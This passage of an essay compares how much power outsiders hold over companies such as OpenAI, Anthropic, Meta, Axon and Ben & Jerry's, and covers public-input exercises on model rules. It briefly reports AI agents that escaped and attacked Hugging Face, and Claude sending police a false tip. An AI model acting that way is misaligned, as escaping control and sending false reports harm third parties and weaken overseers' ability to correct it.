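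OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as that people valued it when a model recognized an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

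OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants had not considered. The company said it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, especially rules that apply across its whole platform.

| Outcome of the review | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Some clarifications and other changes, which OpenAI promised to include in the next version of the Model Spec |
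| Not adopted at that stage | More permissive rules on tailored political content and on erotica |

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) identifies the two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt, one on political content and one on erotica. OpenAI was concerned that a system writing millions of political messages tailored to individual voters could manipulate people on a large scale, even though a single message may be harmless. On erotica, it pointed out that participants had judged answers in isolation, without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

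These are fair reasons, but they also show how little participants could insist on. OpenAI chose the prompts, so it could have included some about mass persuasion or children's safety. It also did not show participants its final proposals, and admits it may have misread what they wanted.

The adopted changes had a clearer route into products than most of Anthropic's public principles, because OpenAI uses the Model Spec to guide training and evaluation. Their practical effect is less certain, because OpenAI announced them before the new version came out and could not yet show that they had changed any model's behavior.

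### Who wrote Claude's 2026 constitution

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a document of more than 35,000 tokens (roughly 25,000 words). The new document mainly explains values and encourages good judgement, but it also includes a few absolute prohibitions. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses it to generate training data and rank answers.

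Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). She and the other lead author, Joe Carlsmith, were both Anthropic employees. The document also credits Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, along with Holden Karnofsky and "several Claude models".

Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the text. Willison (2026) counted 15 external contributors in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergy. Brendan McGuire is a pastor in California with a degree in computer science and mathematics, and Paul Tighe is an Irish bishop who has studied moral theology. Anthropic selected the reviewers and could ignore their comments. It held no public vote on the text, and the Trust has no known role in writing these rules.

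The new format would also make the 2023 exercise harder to repeat. In that exercise, a short statement from Polis could become one of 58 principles. It is less obvious how people would vote on a long argument about when honesty should outweigh kindness, though they could still vote on the cases it is meant to settle, as OpenAI's participants did.

Claude's constitution is the "final authority" on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, and the company expects to revise it in important ways. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary, suggests that Anthropic should promise always to consult both its employee Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to say publicly if it overrides either. That would make revisions more transparent, but it would not give anyone outside the company a right to be consulted.

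### What power the participants held

Participants in both companies' exercises had at most advisory power. They could propose rules or rank answers, but could not choose the questions, approve the final wording or stop the company from releasing a model that didn't reflect their input. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a binding public vote on its models' rules in 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still presents collective alignment as one of the company's "public feedback mechanisms".

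It would have been risky for Anthropic to promise in 2023 to adopt whatever the public approved. The company would have had to train Claude to prefer the response with "the least jealousy towards humans" and to go along with people's questions "without filter", while also refusing to help them break the law. Participants had never seen how a model trained on these rules behaved.

A company could give people more power without accepting every result. After training a test model on the public's rules, it could show the same participants the final wording and the model's answers, and let them reject any rule that had not worked as they intended. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour in future exercises, but to improve their input rather than to give them a right to refuse the result.

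## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. "Alone" means without the consent of the company's managers or investors.

| Case | Strongest decision the outsiders could make alone | Who chose and paid them | Who could overrule them | Use and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive, if one insider voted with them | The board chose its own members; the independent ones held no equity | Nobody directly | Dismissed Sam Altman; took him back within five days |
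| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt a model's release | The Foundation's board, most of whose members also direct the company | The Foundation's board could change the committee's powers after telling California | Requested two delays, without resistance from the company; no known order to halt |
| Anthropic's Trust | Elect four of seven directors | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors; Anthropic covers expenses | Formerly a stockholder supermajority; since the listing, apparently the founders and employees together | Filled its seats late; no known clash with managers |
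| Meta's Oversight Board | Restore or remove a post | Trustees whom Meta selects appoint the members; Meta funds the trust | Nobody on a single post, but Meta writes the content rules | More than 200 decisions; no known refusal to carry out a binding one |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Reportedly, control any AGI that DeepMind built | Not public; DeepMind's founders reportedly had seats | Not public | No known use |
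| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Publish a critical report | DeepMind | DeepMind could close the panel | Two reports; closed after the app moved to Google |
| Google's council | None | Google | Google | Google cancelled it after nine days |
| Axon's ethics board | None | Axon chose the first members and paid them all | Axon | Opposed a Taser drone; Axon announced a bigger one, then paused it when nine members resigned |
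| Facebook's user votes | Settle a policy change, if more than 30% of users voted | Every user could vote | Facebook could abolish the votes | Turnout never came close; Facebook abolished the votes |
| Meta's community forums | None | Polling firms recruited people for Meta | Meta | Meta credits one forum with a muting tool |
| Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI | None | The companies arranged the recruitment | The companies | One principle for Claude; some promised changes to OpenAI's Model Spec |

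No outsiders in these cases are publicly known to have made a lasting decision that was costly to the company and that its managers firmly opposed. Axon's pause comes closest, but Axon had no drone to sell.

### Small decisions and cheap ones

Companies might obey outsiders mainly when the outsiders' power is narrow. Meta, for example, removed Hun Sen's video when the Oversight Board ordered it to, but declined to suspend his accounts when the board only recommended it. OpenAI's board had broader power, because choosing the chief executive affected everything the company did, and the board had to reverse its decision.

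The Safety and Security Committee fits the pattern less well. Delaying a model can cost OpenAI a great deal, but Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, says the company did not resist delays. However, those delays may have been short and inexpensive.

How much a company must give up to follow a decision seems to matter more than the range of subjects that outsiders may decide. Axon's board gave it non-binding advice on both face recognition and a drone. Axon followed the advice on face recognition, which it was not selling, and rejected the advice on the drone, which its chief executive had imagined in a book.

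### Who can rewrite the power

Facebook, Google, Axon and DeepMind could end their arrangements without anyone else's consent, and none of those arrangements lasted much longer than four years. Meta can change the Oversight Board's charter only if the trustees and the board agree, and the board still operates. OpenAI could not simply drop its nonprofit's control either, because two attorneys general could have gone to court.

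But protection from amendment doesn't make a power effective. Nobody could take away the OpenAI board's right to dismiss Altman in 2023, yet he returned as CEO after the board used it. Anthropic's Trust had strong protection against amendment before the listing, but didn't fill enough board seats for a majority until April 2026.

Companies can also leave outsiders' formal power intact but change the conditions under which they use it, as Meta did when it loosened the hate-speech rules that the Oversight Board applies.

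### When staff and investors can leave

OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to move to Microsoft. Soon afterwards, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued more broadly, in Tallarita (2023), *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, that AI companies need such large investments that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". The quotation appears in Fried and Reiter (2026), *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, which compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker.

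Fried and Reiter think the same pressure could restrain OpenAI's current directors. If they stop a project, its engineers may take the idea to a competitor or start their own company. As other companies catch up with OpenAI, holding back one of its models does less to protect the public. Directors who believe this might never use their right to halt a release, even if nobody disputes that right.

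This explanation accounts for the most dramatic defeat in the table but few of the others. Facebook and Google ended their arrangements without any threat from investors. Google's employees helped end its council with a petition and did not have to leave. At Axon, the outsiders themselves left, which helped them.

The threat that employees will leave also seems to depend on whose side the managers take. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to choose between their managers and a group of outsiders, and Microsoft had offered to keep the managers and staff together. Employees did not face that choice over the costly pauses of 2026 or the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's own managers announced both.

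Anthropic's founders can now outvote its public investors, which removes one source of pressure, but employees can still resign and suppliers can still demand payment. If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, they could face much the same problem as OpenAI's board did.

### Information and staff of their own

DeepMind Health's reviewers had a budget, signed no non-disclosure agreements and could ask anything. Axon's board reported that the company had answered all its requests. Good access was not enough to let either group prevent the decision that mattered most to it.

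Outsiders do not always need much access to a company. Meta can refuse to answer the Oversight Board's questions, but the board's members can usually judge a post by reading it.

Information matters far more when outsiders have to judge a chief executive or a model. OpenAI's board relied heavily on a memo whose author had not checked several of its stories with the people involved. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the escaped agents before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic itself took two months to discover that Claude had sent the police a false tip.

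A right to ask questions is of little use in such cases without staff who know what to look for. OpenAI's committee is not publicly known to have such staff. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic's Trust is entitled to a modest sum for its expenses. That might pay for some advice, but probably not for a team that could test a new model.

This explanation is the hardest of the five to test because no case in the table combines a strong power with an independent technical staff.

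### Enforcement from outside

The attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI abandon a plan that its management had announced. They could do this because they had legal authority over the nonprofit. By contrast, nobody could take Facebook to court for ending its votes, or Axon for failing to consult its board about drones in schools.

Meta is the main exception. It carries out the Oversight Board's binding rulings even though users cannot sue if it refuses. Each ruling requires little of the company, and a refusal would be easy to see. OpenAI's board is a different kind of exception, since its legal authority was never in serious doubt, but no court could have ordered 700 people to keep working there.

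Public officials may not always be so attentive. Fried and Reiter cite a 2024 article in which Tallarita warned that state attorneys general are usually too busy and short of staff to police nonprofits properly. Delaware hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for OpenAI's restructuring, which is evidence against that. But the restructuring was a one-time event that the whole industry was watching. Checking every year whether a committee receives the right test results is duller work, and the two offices have not shown publicly how they do it.

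Fan and Nguyen regard the designs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as full of conflicts, and propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Companies could then no longer abolish the committee at will, and their competitors would need one too. But unless the law also said who chose the committee's members and what they could stop, investors and founders could fill it with people who agreed with them.

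Tallarita goes further, accepting that good corporate governance can help during a transition but concluding, in a quote published by Board Agenda, that it "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He argues that if an AI system became uncontrollable, a board that cared about safety would be too late to "pull the plug". The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of the problem, since OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

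Fried and Reiter argue that mission-minded outsiders at one or two companies will do society little good, because other companies will take up the profitable projects they reject. Only a law could bind all the companies, as was true of Axon and its competitors.

### Ben & Jerry's as a test

Ben & Jerry's, a company known for its progressive politics, gave outsiders formal power long before any AI company did. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the two agreed on an unusual board, which Fried and Reiter describe. Nine of its eleven directors were independent of Unilever and chose their own successors. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

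For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements mostly private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The board had made the decision against Unilever's wishes. But the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise the board did not want, that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.

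At least half a dozen US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022, Unilever settled a lawsuit by the licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. Ben & Jerry's board then sued Unilever. Under a settlement that December, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, but by November 2024 the two sides were in court again. According to Fortune, Ben & Jerry's also accused Unilever of dismissing another chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the ice cream maker's activism.

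Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. This removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026, and that the two who remained had links to the owners. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026) reports that Magnum maintains the directors had become "ineligible".

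On 21 August 2026, a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*). He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation could sue on the company's behalf. The 2000 agreement listed all the directors' powers, and a right to sue was not among them (DairyReporter, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The foundation, a charity, had joined the case after its funding stopped (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*).

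The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to court orders against breaches, but the independent directors, whose powers those orders would have protected, had no right to ask for them in the company's name. The judge let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules, so they may still win on that important point. Some claims over money promised in the 2022 settlement also survived.

Ben & Jerry's shows that a board with a narrow remit can still make a very expensive decision. The board had no power over finance, yet one decision about a trademark licence led to lawsuits and divestment from the company's much larger parent. The case also fits the explanations about rewriting and enforcement, since a new owner changed the rules for directors and the directors could not sue in the company's name. The directors' lack of control over staff mattered too, because they could not decide the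 wording of the company's own announcement.

The OpenAI Foundation is better placed to enforce its rights, because it can sue both as a shareholder and under its contract with the company. Anthropic's Trust also holds a share. Either could defend its own rights without first persuading a court that it could speak for the whole company.

### Can outsiders do too much?

Most critics of these arrangements worry that outsiders will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. Nobody can replace the outsiders or easily reward them for serving an open-ended mission well, so Fried and Reiter warn of "double trouble", in which outsiders hurt investors and also set back their own cause. They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the board tried to end certain sales and ended up making them permanent. They think it also happened at OpenAI, where Altman stayed but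 Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually left.

Their account of Ben & Jerry's is persuasive about the sales in Israel but weaker on the cost to investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, and nobody has separated the two effects. The arrangement had also worked for about twenty years without an open breach. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers.

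OpenAI fits their argument less neatly. Murati had pressed for Altman's return, and WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused his dismissal, so the outcome was not clearly the opposite of what the directors wanted. They did fail to keep Altman out, and most of them lost their seats.

For investors, Fried and Reiter recommend a "kill switch" like the stockholder override that Anthropic had before its listing. They admit it also makes the outsiders less able to protect the public. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether it would be worse for outsiders to intervene needlessly or to fail to prevent harm. A needless boycott of one market lost Unilever money and damaged its reputation, while releasing a dangerous model could harm people who aren't investors.

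### Companies owned by foundations

Control by self-appointed outsiders is not always bad for business, since Denmark has a lot of it and is still a reasonable place to invest. Foundations there control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, according to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*. A founder typically gives the company to the foundation late in life and cannot take it back. The foundation's directors usually choose their successors, receive fixed pay and answer to no shareholders.

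In the earlier studies that Hansmann and Thomsen review, these companies were on average about as profitable as comparable ones with ordinary owners. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that they also survive longer, replace their managers less often and borrow less. Research summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024) found that these companies get better loan terms than companies controlled by families or institutional investors.

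A founder can only give away a company that has already succeeded, which may explain part of the longer survival. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) discloses that nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to pay for the research project behind the survival study. The results are also less favorable in Germany, where *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* describes financial performance as "somewhat weak" compared with similar family firms.

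Still, the Danish companies are good evidence that people without shares or bonuses can oversee a large business competently for a long time, but much weaker evidence that such people will stop the business from doing something profitable. Most of these foundations exist to keep a company healthy and give some of its profits to good causes, so they seldom have to choose between their purpose and the company's earnings. Fried and Reiter make the same point about Novo Nordisk and about the US chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling trust uses its income to support a school. OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders power for the occasions when purpose and profit conflict.

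Hansmann and Thomsen also scored 110 Danish foundations on how far their rules and structure led directors to see decisions as a real owner would. Companies whose foundations scored higher performed better, possibly because such directors are less likely to fall under the influence of the company's managers. That independence would be useful at an AI company too. But foundations also score higher when their structure leads directors to pay attention to profit. A trustee who thought exactly like an owner would look after Anthropic's business well but might judge poorly whether to delay its most profitable model.

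Denmark offers one useful model, in that its foundations must publish annual reports and the government supervises them. Anthropic's trust agreement, by contrast, remained private until the company went public.

### The limits of the evidence

The table has only eleven rows, and several describe bodies that had no power to decide anything. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies anywhere that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed people whose mission conflicts sharply with those investors' interests. With so few cases, readers could mistake the effects of one unusual chief executive or one badly planned week for a general pattern.

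The companies also designed most of the arrangements themselves. Meta may obey the Oversight Board because the board's power is narrow, or it may have given the board narrow power because it already knew which decisions it was willing to obey. Comparing the cases cannot show which explanation is right. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the most useful exception, because two states made the company accept terms it had not proposed.

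Many of the documents are private, including DeepMind's agreement with Google, WilmerHale's full report and the resolution that defines the powers of OpenAI's safety committee. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's comes from lawsuits, which tend to follow failures. If a trustee quietly talked a chief executive out of a bad idea, there would be no court record of it.

Unused powers are especially hard to judge. Anthropic has had no public crisis like those at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter suggest several possible reasons, including the company's youth, the people involved and the kill switch, but conclude, "We don't know why." The Trust may have deterred managers from reckless choices, or the managers may never have considered it.

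Records from before a decision would help to tell these apart. If minutes or drafts showed that managers had changed a launch plan because they expected the trustees to object, that would be evidence that the Trust's power had influenced a decision without anyone using it. Kolter's testimony about OpenAI is the nearest thing to such a record, and it became public only because Elon Musk sued.
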